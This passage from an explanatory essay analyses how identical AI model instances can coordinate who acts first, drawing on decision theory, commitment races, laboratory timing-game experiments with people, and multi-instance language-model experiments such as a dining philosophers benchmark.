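At δ = 0.99, the copies each publish with probability 0.09 per round, wait about 5 rounds and earn 2.73 each. The equilibrium players wait 51 rounds and earn 1.98 each. As δ rises toward 1, delay reduces payoffs less, so copies with a joint policy can wait longer to avoid clashes, and their payoff approaches the 3 that an assigned order would give. Players who each choose their own best reply also wait longer, but this offsets the gain, and they never earn more than 2.

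A joint policy need not involve roles. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that each choose *a*, *b* or *c*. They each get 1 if all choose *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the rest choose *c*. Identical robots do best by all choosing *a*, because choosing at random would reach the better outcome at most 39% of the time. Similarly, if two instances could both use a public standard format without either publishing an interface, and this gave each of them 2.5, they should do that rather than randomize for an expected 2.28. If they had a label to assign the order, they should go back to having a leader.

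### Whether a copy would keep to its draw

A joint policy is useful only if each copy follows its draw. Suppose that in the one-round game, both copies have agreed to publish with probability 1/2, and one of them has just drawn "publish". If it publishes, it gets 2 when the other has drawn "wait" and 0 when the other has drawn "publish", for an average of 1. A causal reasoner takes the other's behavior as given. If it waits, it gets 4 when the other publishes, for an average of 2, so it ignores its draw and waits.

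A functional reasoner compares two rules for copies that draw "publish". If they all go ahead, it expects a payoff of 1. If they all wait, nobody ever publishes and it gets 0. It therefore publishes. An evidential reasoner also publishes, as long as it believes that its response to the draw is evidence of how the other copy would respond to the same draw.

The temptation to wait is larger when rounds repeat. A copy that never published would earn about 3.04 instead of 2.28 if the other kept publishing with probability 0.24, but the two would deadlock if both did this.

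Hofstadter reports that many people object to rolling a die in the Platonia dilemma because a player who rolls "don't reply" can win only by replying anyway, and so has no reason to obey the roll. He answered that a player who would ignore an unwelcome roll never really decided to follow the die. For players who doubted their own willpower, he imagined a button that rolls the die and then sends the reply or not, with no way to intervene. A developer could do something similar for instances by having a program draw the number and, depending on the result, publish for them.

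Causal decision theorists can accept much of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to reconcile the two sides over Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure as the twin prisoner's dilemma. On this view, it can be rational to cultivate a disposition even though the act it later produces is irrational. A causal reasoner that could write one rule for two future copies would choose the joint policy, because writing the rule would cause both to follow it. *Anthropic decision theory* makes a similar point, that causal agents would want to prescribe linked decisions to their future copies. But if one of those copies could then revise the rule for itself alone, it would do so.

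The conflict disappears when both copies care only about the finished program. If success is worth 3 to each, whoever leads, the best joint policy is still *p* ≈ 0.24, and each copy's expected payoff is still 2.28. A copy now expects 2.28 whether it publishes or waits, so it has no reason to ignore its draw. Emmons and colleagues prove that in any game where every player gets the same payoff, no player can gain by departing alone from the best rule that identical players could share. The same is true of a shared rule that is only better than any slightly different one.

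Emmons and colleagues' main example is two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. Each taxi should toss a fair coin, which gives 1.5 on average, and neither can improve on that by itself. But they could improve on it together if one became slightly more likely to drive home and the other slightly more likely to drive to work. Emmons and colleagues show that, apart from degenerate cases, rules that involve randomizing can always be improved in this way. This helps copies that can be told apart, since any small difference could lead them towards separate roles.

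With an assigned order, the copies don't have to settle which decision theory is right, even when they have separate payoffs. If the rule is "storage leads" and the display instance will follow it, the storage instance gets 2 by publishing now and at most 1.8 by waiting a round, so it should publish now under causal, evidential or functional decision theory.

### Copies that are only similar

Two instances with the same weights may have read different text, so one can't be sure that the other will reason as it does. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that imperfect similarity weakens the dependence between two decisions without removing it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of two players in a prisoner's dilemma whose decisions match 80% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2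 × 5 = 1.8 for defecting. Cooperating is better when the decisions match more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the time. A functional reasoner defects against a player whose way of deciding is unrelated to its own.

The same test works for a copy that has drawn "publish" in the interface example. Let *r* be the probability that the other copy would respond to that draw in the same way, and suppose that otherwise it obeys its draw. Publishing is worth 1, as before. Waiting is worth 2 on average if the other copy obeys its draw and nothing if it reasons the same way, so the expected value of waiting is 2(1 − *r*). The copy should publish if *r* is above 1/2. The threshold is also 1/2 in the game with rounds if the alternative is never publishing.

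If the copies know that they are only similar, they can choose a less demanding policy from the start. Suppose each believes that its choice of *p* fixes the other's with probability *r* and has no effect on it otherwise. In the one-round game, the symmetric solution is

*p* = (1 + 2*r*) / (3(1 + *r*)).

This rises from the equilibrium value of 1/3 when *r* = 0 to 1/2 when *r* = 1. At *r* = 0.5 it is 0.44, and each copy earns 1.48, nearly as much as under the best joint policy. Copies therefore don't need to match perfectly to gain from choosing jointly, but they need some way to estimate *r*.

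That estimate is a weak point of the approach. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that choosing a policy instead of a single act isn't enough to make twins cooperate, because one twin's policy doesn't physically affect the other's. The policies are linked only if a twin treats the other's policy as a logical consequence of its own, and a full account would need a formal theory of logical causality. Without one, a copy that has read different text from its twin has no agreed method for estimating how strongly their decisions are linked.

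Small doubts can also grow. Hofstadter discusses a game suggested by Bob Wolf, in which twenty people each face a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. A player who wavers slightly realizes that the others are probably wavering too. That makes pushing more attractive, and since the others can reason the same way, they become more likely to push. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". Holding back is the better choice only if each of the other nineteen is at least 89% likely to hold back, compared with 10% with just one other player.

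Doubt works differently in the interface example. A copy that suspects the other of holding out has more reason to publish, and the other copy will reason the same way. This makes holding out less likely, so the suspicion doesn't grow into a deadlock, though it can still lead both copies to publish at once.

Copies do best when they reason alike but make their random draws independently. Reasoning alike lets each copy rely on the other to follow the policy. Two instances with the same weights and text but separate random number generators come close to this.

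### A prisoner's dilemma in which players can wait

Copies in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma do not need different roles. But if they can see each other's moves in a log and wait before choosing, they may start to compete over who goes first. The figures in this example are also original calculations.

Take Hofstadter's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, each copy may cooperate or wait. If one cooperates while the other waits, the follower sees this and then makes its own choice. Assume that it returns the cooperation with probability 0.8 and defects otherwise. The leader then expects

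L = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4,

and the follower expects

F = 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4.

If both cooperate in the same round, each gets B = 3. The payoffs are ordered F > B > L, as in the repair example.

With a discount factor of 0.9 and no last round, let *p* be the probability that each copy cooperates in a given round. Cooperating is worth 3*p* + 2.4(1 − *p*), or 2.4 + 0.6*p*. Waiting is worth 3.4 if the other cooperates, and otherwise leads to the same situation a round later. The two are equal when

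2.4 + 0.6*p* = 3.4*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)(2.4 + 0.6*p*).

This gives *p* ≈ 0.23 and a payoff of about 2.54 to each copy, after an average of 1.5 rounds of waiting. If both copies cooperate in the first round, each gets 3. No joint policy does better, since a leader and a follower get only 2.9 on average.

| Chance that the follower returns cooperation | L | F | Chance of cooperating per round | Payoff to each |
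|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.09 | 1.91 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.23 | 2.54 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 0.43 | 2.83 |

The example assumes that nobody opens by defecting, that followers answer a defection by defecting, and that waiting forever yields 0. In all three rows, opening with a defection would yield less than the equilibrium does. This is no longer true at a return rate of 0.95, where each copy would cooperate at once about two-thirds of the time and the other could earn about 3.6 by defecting in the first round.

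The return rate of 0.8 is the most important assumption, because the payoffs give no reason for it. A follower that reasons causally would always take 5 instead of 3. A functional reasoner doesn't have to return its twin's cooperation either. The twins' outputs must match when their inputs match, but the follower has read an entry that the leader hadn't when it chose. A copy that waits for information therefore loses the guarantee of matching choices that made cooperation safe. It can restore that guarantee by treating the whole plan, including what to do after seeing the other cooperate, as one choice for both copies. If the plan is always to return cooperation, L and F both equal 3, and neither copy gains by waiting.

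The option to wait can help or hurt the copies, depending on what they would have done without it. If both would have defected and earned 1 each, they gain from the option, provided that followers return cooperation often enough. If both would have cooperated, they lose about 0.46 each when they choose jointly what to do but individually when to do it. Each can then earn 3.4 by waiting while the other cooperates immediately, so both start to wait. If they also choose the timing jointly, they cooperate in the first round and lose nothing.

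### When each copy wants to commit first

In other games, both copies would rather move first. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then does better by swerving. *The Commitment Races problem*, a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about, so according to the post, each has a reason to commit as early as possible, before it has thought carefully. If both commit without knowing that the other has, the result can be disastrous for both.

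The example of two copies claiming the better of two tasks (L = 4, F = 2, B = 0) has the same structure. The comparison below with the interface example uses original calculations with a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Equilibrium when both want to follow | Best joint policy in either game | Equilibrium when both want to lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting per round | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Average rounds of waiting | 5.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
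| Chance of a clash | 4% | 14% | 37% |
| Payoff to each | 1.84 | 2.28 | 1.84 |

The best joint policy is the same in both games, because a copy that doesn't yet know its role cares only about the average of L and F. Players who each make their best reply act too late in one game and too early in the other, and lose the same amount in both.

The two problems can also occur together. In the interface example, each copy wants to publish second but wants to be the first to announce "I will never publish". If the other copy reads and believes this, it has to publish and accept 2, so the copies race to announce first. If both post the announcement in the same round and keep to it, they deadlock.

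Kokotajlo adds that "first" means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, regardless of clock time. An agent can learn this by reasoning about the other as well as by watching it. Demski calls this ordering logical time (*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, 2018) and warns that it is an informal aid to intuition. A chess player who imagines a line of play, sees that it loses and chooses another move is logically later than the imagined game. Two agents that try to predict each other are competing to be logically later, but in chicken it can be better to be earlier.

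Identical copies with equal time to think have no obvious way to get ahead of each other. Demski suggests that an agent can predict how a game will go by considering easier versions of it, including the same game with less time to think. Suppose one copy works out that both would publish if they had less time, so it decides to wait. Its twin reasons the same way and also waits. If both think one step further, each expects the other to wait, so both publish, and neither has taken a different role from the other.

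Demski also thinks that looking at such versions makes a one-off game resemble a repeated one, so players could use strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. This could support cooperation even in a single prisoner's dilemma, but repeated games can have almost any outcome in equilibrium, including very bad ones. He reports that one type of idealized agent, which learns about other agents' reasoning, roughly reaches a correlated equilibrium, where players follow a shared signal and none gains by being the only one to ignore it. A reply to the identifiability post gives the example of a traffic light, which in the game of chicken can let each driver go straight half the time. Two copies also need a shared signal that tells them apart.

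Critics have questioned how serious commitment races are. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before looking at the other's commitment. If both agents also make moderate demands, a small conflict between them does little damage. In the post's example, two agents dividing a pie each demand 51% and commit to limited penalties if they get less, and each ends up with 47%.

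Days later, the author acknowledged a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might do better by making an exception and giving in to opponents that had committed without knowing about the exception, since this wouldn't encourage anyone to commit. But if agents make that exception, committing early and blindly becomes advantageous again. A commenter suggested that agents instead refuse unfair demands, even when refusing leaves them worse off. This discourages commitment races by making it less advantageous to become the kind of agent that makes such demands.

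Kokotajlo's example of a disaster involves two AI systems that punish unfair demands but have slightly different ideas of what is fair. Two copies with the same weights have an advantage in such a dispute because they are likely to share a standard of fairness, unless their contexts have led them to different ones. However, the role of leader can't be divided between them, so the nearest equivalent to an equal split is to give each copy an even chance of leading.

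Conditional commitments have a similar limit. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can commit to cooperate if and only if the other does, because they agree on which outcome to aim for. In chicken, each player prefers the efficient outcome in which the other swerves, so commitment races remain possible. The interface example is like chicken. If each copy commits to publish if and only if the other waits, both commitments hold whether storage or display leads, so the copies still have to choose which one leads.

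## Experiments with people who choose when to move

Economists have tested many of these predictions by paying people, mostly students, according to how well they do in timing games. Some games reward leading and others reward following. Some of the players' success in taking different roles came from differences in their habits.

### Quantity games with two periods

*To commit or not to commit*, by Huck, Müller and Normann, tests action commitment, in which a player either fixes an action early or waits to see what the other did. Pairs of students acted as firms choosing quantities. If one firm commits early to 12 units and the other waits, then makes 6, the leader earns 72 and the follower 36. In simultaneous play, each makes 8 and earns 64. These payoffs are four times those in the earlier example of two such firms. Hamilton and Slutsky's theory favored the outcome with one leader and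 one follower.

Thirty students played 30 rounds, with a new random partner each time. They committed early in 61% of cases, but chose 12 in only a tenth of those. One student led with a large quantity and the other gave the best reply in just 5.4% of the 445 pairings. The most common equilibrium outcome, at 14.4%, was simultaneous play with 8 units each. Another 40 students played ten rounds of a simpler version with only three quantities. Leader-follower equilibria were about as rare (5%), while the simultaneous outcome rose to 45%, so the complexity of the larger game doesn't explain why the prediction failed.

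These figures depend on quantities as well as timing. The paper's counts show that the students moved in different periods in 47% of pairings in both versions. If each student independently committed early 61% of the time, this would happen in 2 × 0.61 × 0.39, or 48%, of pairings. So the students took different roles no more often than they would have by choosing independently at random.

Leaders also earned less than the theory assumes, because followers retaliated by producing more. If a leader produces 12 units and the follower produces 8 instead of 6, the follower's profit falls by 4 and the leader's by 24. In the simpler version, followers produced more than their most profitable quantity in 17 of the 27 cases in which a leader had chosen 12. In the larger version, followers should have produced half a unit less for each extra unit the leader produced, but in the last 15 rounds they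 produced 0.44 more. Students who committed early to 12 earned 33 on average, compared with 59 for those who committed to 8 and 54 for those who waited. Huck and colleagues suggest that followers disliked earning half as much as the leader.

Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) offer another explanation, based on a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. With a realistic average number of steps, their model rules out the leader-follower equilibria and produces simultaneous outcomes, including some in which both players wait. Adding random errors lets it reproduce the main features of the data.

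Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, used the same market but had players announce which period they would move in before choosing quantities. Under this rule, called observable delay, moving early is best whatever the other player does, so all 70 students should have chosen the early period. Among the 50 who changed partners every round, the share choosing early rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. The 20 who kept the same partner chose early only about half the time throughout.

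The table gives rounded shares of pairings. The first two rows are calculated from the counts in *To commit or not to commit*.

| Rules and players | Both early | Different periods | Both late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action commitment, 13 quantities | 38% | 47% | 16% |
| Action commitment, 3 quantities | 11% | 47% | 43% |
| Observable delay, changing partners, last ten rounds | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Observable delay, same partner, last ten rounds | 32% | 42% | 26% |

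Students who kept the same partner moved in the same period more often as they gained experience. One student moved before the other in 66% of pairings in the first ten rounds, but in only 42% in the last ten. Some pairs settled on the early period and others on the late one.

Part of the reason may be that, with changing partners, both leaders and followers earned less than players who moved simultaneously. In the published version, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006) conclude that, given how people chose quantities, the timing game resembled a coordination game with two symmetric equilibria. A player who expects the other to wait then has a reason to wait too.

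Fonseca and colleagues also suspect that some people simply prefer to put off a decision. They cite experiments by Tykocinski and Ruffle in which people often delayed a choice even when waiting gave them no new information. This preference differs from a second-mover advantage, but it could lengthen delays in games that have one.

In all these quantity games, leading is an advantage if followers play their best replies. The games therefore test the two-period models, but not what people do when each wants the other to go first. A game in which firms set prices would be a closer test, because both firms gain from moving in turn and the follower gains more.

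### Contributions to a shared good

Moving in turn can also help both players when one knows something that the other doesn't. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005), in *After you*, studied this with 144 students in 18-round sessions. Each player could keep 40 pence or contribute it to a shared good. A contribution paid each player 0, 30 or 60 pence, depending on the good's quality. Only one player learned the quality before choosing. In a third of the sessions, the two first voted on whether the uninformed player should see the informed player's choice before choosing. Unless both voted for this, they chose simultaneously.

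The order of moves matters most at the middle value. A lone contributor gets back only 30 of the 40 pence, but if both contribute, each gets 60. An uninformed player who sees a contribution can infer that the value is 30 or 60, which makes contributing worthwhile on average. The informed player can therefore contribute and expect to be copied. At this value, informed players contributed 80% of the time when the other player would see their choice and 7% of the time when the other player would not.

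Of 432 pairs that voted, 81% chose to move in turn. The leader then earned about 67 pence a round and the follower 71, while players who moved at the same time earned 53 and 54. These payoffs have the same order as in the interface example, F above L above B, though F was only slightly above L.

This success rate is far above the 44% that the symmetric equilibrium gives for the interface example, but the rules made the task easier. Only the informed player could lead, so the pair only had to decide whether to have a leader, not who it would be. Even so, 18% of the informed players' votes were against going first, while 1% of the uninformed players' votes were against going second. The informed players who voted against going first in later rounds had been copied a little less often in the early rounds, 79% of the time compared with 87% for the others.

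Potters and colleagues also imposed the order of moves on some groups. These groups contributed more overall than those that voted on the order, because disagreements in the vote left a fifth of pairs moving simultaneously. But *To lead or not to lead* reports that groups with voluntary leaders did better in a public goods game than those with appointed leaders. A leader's willingness may therefore matter when they have to set an example, even if appointing one settles who moves first.

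Potters and colleagues found that when players moved in turn, 85% of followers matched a contribution. That is close to the 80% assumed in the earlier prisoner's dilemma with waiting, but it gives that assumption little support because the incentives differ. A follower in the prisoner's dilemma gives up money by returning cooperation, while followers in this experiment could expect to gain by copying someone who knew more.

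Nosenzo and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tested a different danger, that a person who values a shared good highly can commit early to giving little and so reduce the total contributed. According to an earlier version of the paper, theory predicts this harmful order under action commitment and a better one under observable delay. In the laboratory, people behaved similarly under both rules. They avoided the harmful order and tended to delay their contributions, even where theory gave one player a reason to commit first.

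Evidence from a related game is less clear. In the 2018 working paper *Endogenous Timing and Income Inequality in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Itaya, Mizushima and Kurosaka reported that their laboratory results supported their predictions about contributions but not about timing. The abstract of the published version instead presents the study's results as experimentally confirmed.

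### Waiting for someone else to volunteer

Volunteer's dilemmas more closely resemble the case of two instances that each do better if the other leads. One person's effort benefits the whole group, but those who don't volunteer do better than the one who does. Otsubo and Rapoport (2008), in *Dynamic Volunteer's Dilemmas over a Finite Horizon*, gave every player the same payoffs and a limited number of periods in which to volunteer. Everyone's payoff, including the volunteer's, fell the longer the group waited for someone to volunteer.

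For each player, there is an equilibrium in which that player volunteers immediately and the others wait. The groups mostly failed to coordinate on any of these equilibria. On average, people volunteered earlier than the equilibrium predictions, and they volunteered more readily when it cost less. Some were much more willing than others to leave the job to someone else.

Acting earlier than the equilibrium predicts can benefit everyone. In the interface example with rounds, each copy publishes with probability 0.08 per round in equilibrium, but both do better if they use the same higher probability, up to 0.54. Above that, the extra clashes outweigh the time saved. Acting at the same time does less harm to people in an ordinary volunteer's dilemma, where a second volunteer usually only wastes effort, than to two copies that publish incompatible interfaces.

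Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2001), in *Volunteering a Public Service*, tested a war of attrition in which players differed and knew one another's costs. The experiment was based on Bilodeau and Slivinski's *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, which predicts that, other things being equal, the volunteer will be the person who has the highest ratio of benefit to cost, is the most impatient, or stands to benefit for longest. In the only equilibrium that survives reasoning backwards from the end of the game, that person volunteers immediately.

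People often waited, even though the equilibrium predicted no delay. Bilodeau and colleagues concluded that their subjects had not seen this equilibrium as the obvious way to play. Their result differs from Otsubo and Rapoport's partly because the two predictions differ. When theory predicts no delay, mistakes can only make people move later, but when it predicts some delay, people can move too early or too late. The result still matters for copies with known differences, because a difference large enough to determine the leader in theory may not prevent waiting in practice.

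In *The Effect of Observability on Volunteers Dilemma*, Lien, Xiao and Zheng found that when players could watch the shared good being produced, people were less likely to volunteer and groups were less likely to produce it. A shared log may have the same effect on instances.

In *The infinitely repeated volunteer's dilemma*, two players repeatedly faced the same unwelcome job. When volunteering cost them both the same, they mostly took turns. When it cost one player less, that player was more likely to volunteer. If chance decided each time who had the lower cost, the players didn't coordinate perfectly on having that player volunteer. If the same player always had the lower cost, behavior varied widely between pairs.

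### How long people hold out

In *Less fighting than expected*, Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008) had people play a war of attrition. Two players competed for a prize of 100 while a clock ran. In the main version, each player paid between 2.2 and 4.4 per second and knew only their own rate. Both saw their costs rise on the screen, and the first to stop the clock lost the prize. They played 24 rounds, usually changing partners every six.

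In equilibrium, a player with cost *c* per second should hold out for

(100/2.2) × ln[2.2*c* / (4.4(*c* − 2.2))]

seconds. The formula gives about 42 seconds for a cost of 2.75, 18 seconds for 3.3 and 5 seconds for 4. Players with lower costs did tend to stay longer, but on average people held out for about 18% less time than the equilibrium predicts. Together they lost 21% less than predicted while waiting.

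Collusion between regular partners doesn't seem to explain this behavior, since people who changed partners every round behaved much the same. Players also didn't move closer to the equilibrium with practice. Risk aversion could explain the behavior, because in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's model, players who dislike risk in a standard way hold out for less time whatever their cost.

It may also matter whether people decide in advance or while they wait. In another version, players named their maximum time in advance and the computer worked out the result immediately. The strategic problem was the same, but these players chose times only 8% below equilibrium on average, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Watching losses mount may encourage people to give up, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two versions differ.

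Most earlier experiments found that people bid too much, rather than holding back, in contests of this kind where both sides must pay their whole bid even if the rival would have given up sooner.

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante found a closer match to theory in a 2013 experiment on firms leaving an overcrowded market. Players also had private costs. They left close to the predicted times, and the less efficient firm tended to leave first. So people don't consistently wait more or less time than equilibrium predicts. Both experiments test the equilibrium for players with private differences, rather than the one in which identical players must randomize.

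### When quick reactions replace waiting

If both players can change their actions quickly, they can respond to each other without waiting for either one to commit. Friedman and Oprea tested this in 2012 with a 60-second prisoner's dilemma. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and their earnings built up continuously.

In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. It was less than half that when the minute was divided into eight periods, and close to zero when people chose only once. People cooperated more when the periods were shorter, and with one-second periods the results were close to those in continuous time.

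When players can respond quickly, one who cooperates first loses only a moment's earnings if the other doesn't follow, because they can go back to defecting. The payoff from leading, L, is therefore slightly below the payoff from cooperating together. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with waiting, each player made one irreversible choice, so a leader lost the whole payoff if the follower defected.

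Two instances could get a similar benefit by dividing a job into small exchanges, so that either could stop if the other didn't do its share. Checking the log more often wouldn't be enough if each still had to make a large commitment that it couldn't take back, such as an interface that can't easily be changed. Quick reactions help less in that case than in a game whose payoffs build up second by second.

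### Why strangers may separate more often than copies

The experiments show how often different people take different roles, which can exaggerate how well two copies of one player would do. Suppose each person has some fixed probability of moving early. Let *m* be the average of these probabilities across the population and *V* their variance, a measure of how much people differ. Two strangers move in different periods with probability

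2*m*(1 − *m*).

Two copies of a randomly chosen person share the same probability but make separate draws. On average, they move in different periods with probability

2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*V*.

Copies therefore separate less often than strangers unless everyone has the same probability of moving early. For example, if half the population moves early 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, two strangers separate in 50% of cases and two copies in only 18%. If each person never varies their choice, strangers may still separate half the time, but copies never do.

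Real players fall in between. In the 30-round version of *To commit or not to commit*, five of the 30 students almost always committed early and three almost always waited. Suppose those eight made their usual choice 95% of the time and the other 22 all had the same probability of committing early. Two copies of the same student would then make different choices in about 37% of cases, compared with 48% for two different students. The true figure for copies would probably be lower, because the other 22 also differed from one another. Some students also changed their choices in response to experience, and two copies with the same experience would tend to change in the same way.

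Private costs pose a similar problem. Two people in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's war of attrition usually had different costs, and so different times to stop. Two copies with the same cost would not have that difference. Two instances with the same weights and nearly the same text would also lack the differences in patience, attitude to risk and beliefs found between people.

People can also coordinate using differences that have nothing to do with skill or preference. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) describes a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and others in which two players wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. When they chose simultaneously, play settled into a mixed equilibrium. When they knew who had chosen first, they tended to coordinate on that player's preferred outcome, even though the second player couldn't see the choice.

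Order doesn't always have this effect. Capra and colleagues' own experiment used two games, each with only one equilibrium. In the traveler's dilemma, where two people claim compensation and the lower claim earns a bonus, 37% of first movers made the equilibrium claim, compared with 15% of second movers. In a game about trusting another player with money, order made no significant difference. Order probably helps most when there are several equilibria and players need a reason to choose one.

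A visible start time could provide that reason for two instances. Both would have to interpret the start times the same way. People may do this by habit, but a developer can specify the interpretation for the instances.

Taking turns could also work if the same instances share a series of jobs. Two identical copies would still need a random draw or a label to decide who leads the first job. After that, they could check the log, and whoever led the last job would follow in the next.

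## Experiments with instances of language models

Differences in habit helped people take different roles. Two instances of one model lack most of these differences, so they should find it harder to do the same. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly in games where every instance chooses at the same time, though two of the experiments also let instances wait.

### The dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, from 1965, is a standard way to study deadlock. Philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all take the fork on their left at once, everyone holds one fork and waits for a neighbor to put one down.

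In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five instances of one model play five philosophers. At each step, an instance could grab the left or right fork, release what it held, or wait. It could see who held the forks beside it. Its instructions were to avoid deadlock, maximize the group's meals, and share them fairly. A philosopher who got both forks ate and put them down automatically. A run lasted up to 30 steps.

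The table shows the results without messages. Meals are group totals per run, calculated from the published rates.

| Player | Deadlock, all at once | Meals | Deadlock, turn by turn | Meals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 13.4 | 0% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 13.7 | 60% | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 13.1 | 25% | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 8.1 | 0% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 4.4 | 0% | 1.7 |
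| Random play | 13.3% | 9.1 | 0% | 1.4 |

When all five players acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play did. Copies that reason alike often all grab on the same side, which random players seldom do. However, each figure comes from only 20 or 30 runs, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.2's deadlock rate (11% to 47%) overlaps the one for random play (5% to 30%).

These deadlocks weren't necessarily permanent, because Hasan and BusiReddyGari recorded one as soon as all five philosophers held one fork each, when any of them could still have put its fork down. Grok 4.1 deadlocked in 70% of runs, yet its philosophers ate about as much as GPT-5.2's. Such a deadlock also begins with all the philosophers acting too soon, so it has as much in common with two clashing interfaces as with two instances that never publish.

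The turn-by-turn version is closer to a shared log, because each instance saw what the previous one had done. The order of turns also distinguished the instances, and four of the six kinds of player never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 was the main exception, stalling in 60% of its 20 runs. In the stalled runs, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% in Gemini's runs, and most of the rest were failed attempts to grab a fork. No instance in those stalled runs ever held two forks or put one down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that Claude and Grok tend to wait by default when they take turns.

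The scoring makes this result hard to interpret. Stalls at the time limit count as deadlocks, and the stated rule also counts any run that ends before every philosopher has eaten a set number of meals. Gemini's turn-by-turn runs averaged 1.7 meals among five philosophers, so at least 65% of those runs can't have fed everyone, yet none counted as a deadlock. Claude's philosophers ate more on average despite the stalls. Either the scoring used a different rule from the one described, or it didn't apply the rule equally to all models.

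The stalls show that a model can wait too much even without a reward for going second. The Claude instances shared a goal, and no philosopher earned more for letting another go first, so the stalls don't show that a second-mover advantage made Claude wait.

### What broke the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the set-up for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often when all five acted at once.

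| Change | Deadlock | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 4.4 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 4.2 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 16.7 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 16.0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 8.2 |
| Prompt: predict what the neighbors will do | 5% | 17.6 |
| Prompt: sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing | 0% | 8.3 |
| Prompt: even numbers start on the right, odd on the left | 0% | 22.0 |

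One round of messages barely helped. All five instances wrote their messages before reading anyone else's, so they could all announce the same plan. With three rounds, they could respond to one another and revise their plans, and they followed their stated plans 76% of the time. Exact copies would have kept making the same choices as one another through any number of rounds, so the messages must have relied on some difference between the instances, such as their names, seats or sampling.

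The last two prompts, one using random timing and the other using a numbered rule as a label, both prevented deadlock in all 20 runs. The philosophers ate 22 meals with the numbered rule and about 8 with random timing. This fits the theory of timing games, in which labels avoid the delay that random draws cause. However, the random-timing prompt gave no probabilities, so the instances may have waited longer than they needed to.

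Groups of ten instances deadlocked less often than groups of five, and Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10%. In a larger group, it is less likely that every instance will hold one fork at the same time. A larger group wouldn't help in the interface example, where two instances publishing at the same time are enough to cause a clash.

A set-up with no deadlocks in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 16%. The tests of prompts, memory and repeated rounds of messages used only Gemini. All five models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. The large differences between set-ups are therefore more informative than the exact rates.

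### How often copies choose alike

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often separate instances give the same answer. They asked 16 models twelve open questions, such as "name a city", 50 times each in three versions. In the first version, any valid answer would do. In the second, the instances were told that they would be rewarded only if their answer matched another player's, and in the third, only if it differed. About 300 people answered the same questions. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

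| Players | Any answer | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Instances of different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The models responded to the reward for differing, often writing in their reasoning that they should choose something obscure. But two copies can easily settle on the same obscure answer. Results varied widely between models. With this reward, instances of DeepSeek-R1 agreed only 11% of the time, while instances of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, about as often as in the other two versions.

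Raising the temperature made copies agree less often in all three versions, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. Even copies run at extreme temperatures were worse at differing than people. Copies also did better at differing when told to list many valid answers and then pick one at random.

The 27% figure doesn't apply to a choice between acting and waiting, because there are only two options. Even copies of the most varied model would have at least a 50% chance of making the same choice in any one round, unless something distinguished them.

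### Why labels, temperature and prediction failed

In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues tested three possible ways of separating copies. Two instances of Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as colored balls. In the competitive version, a target counted only if exactly one instance chose it, so a pair that never chose the same target needed four steps. In the cooperative version, both had to choose the same target in the same step. The instances saw each other's past choices but couldn't send messages.

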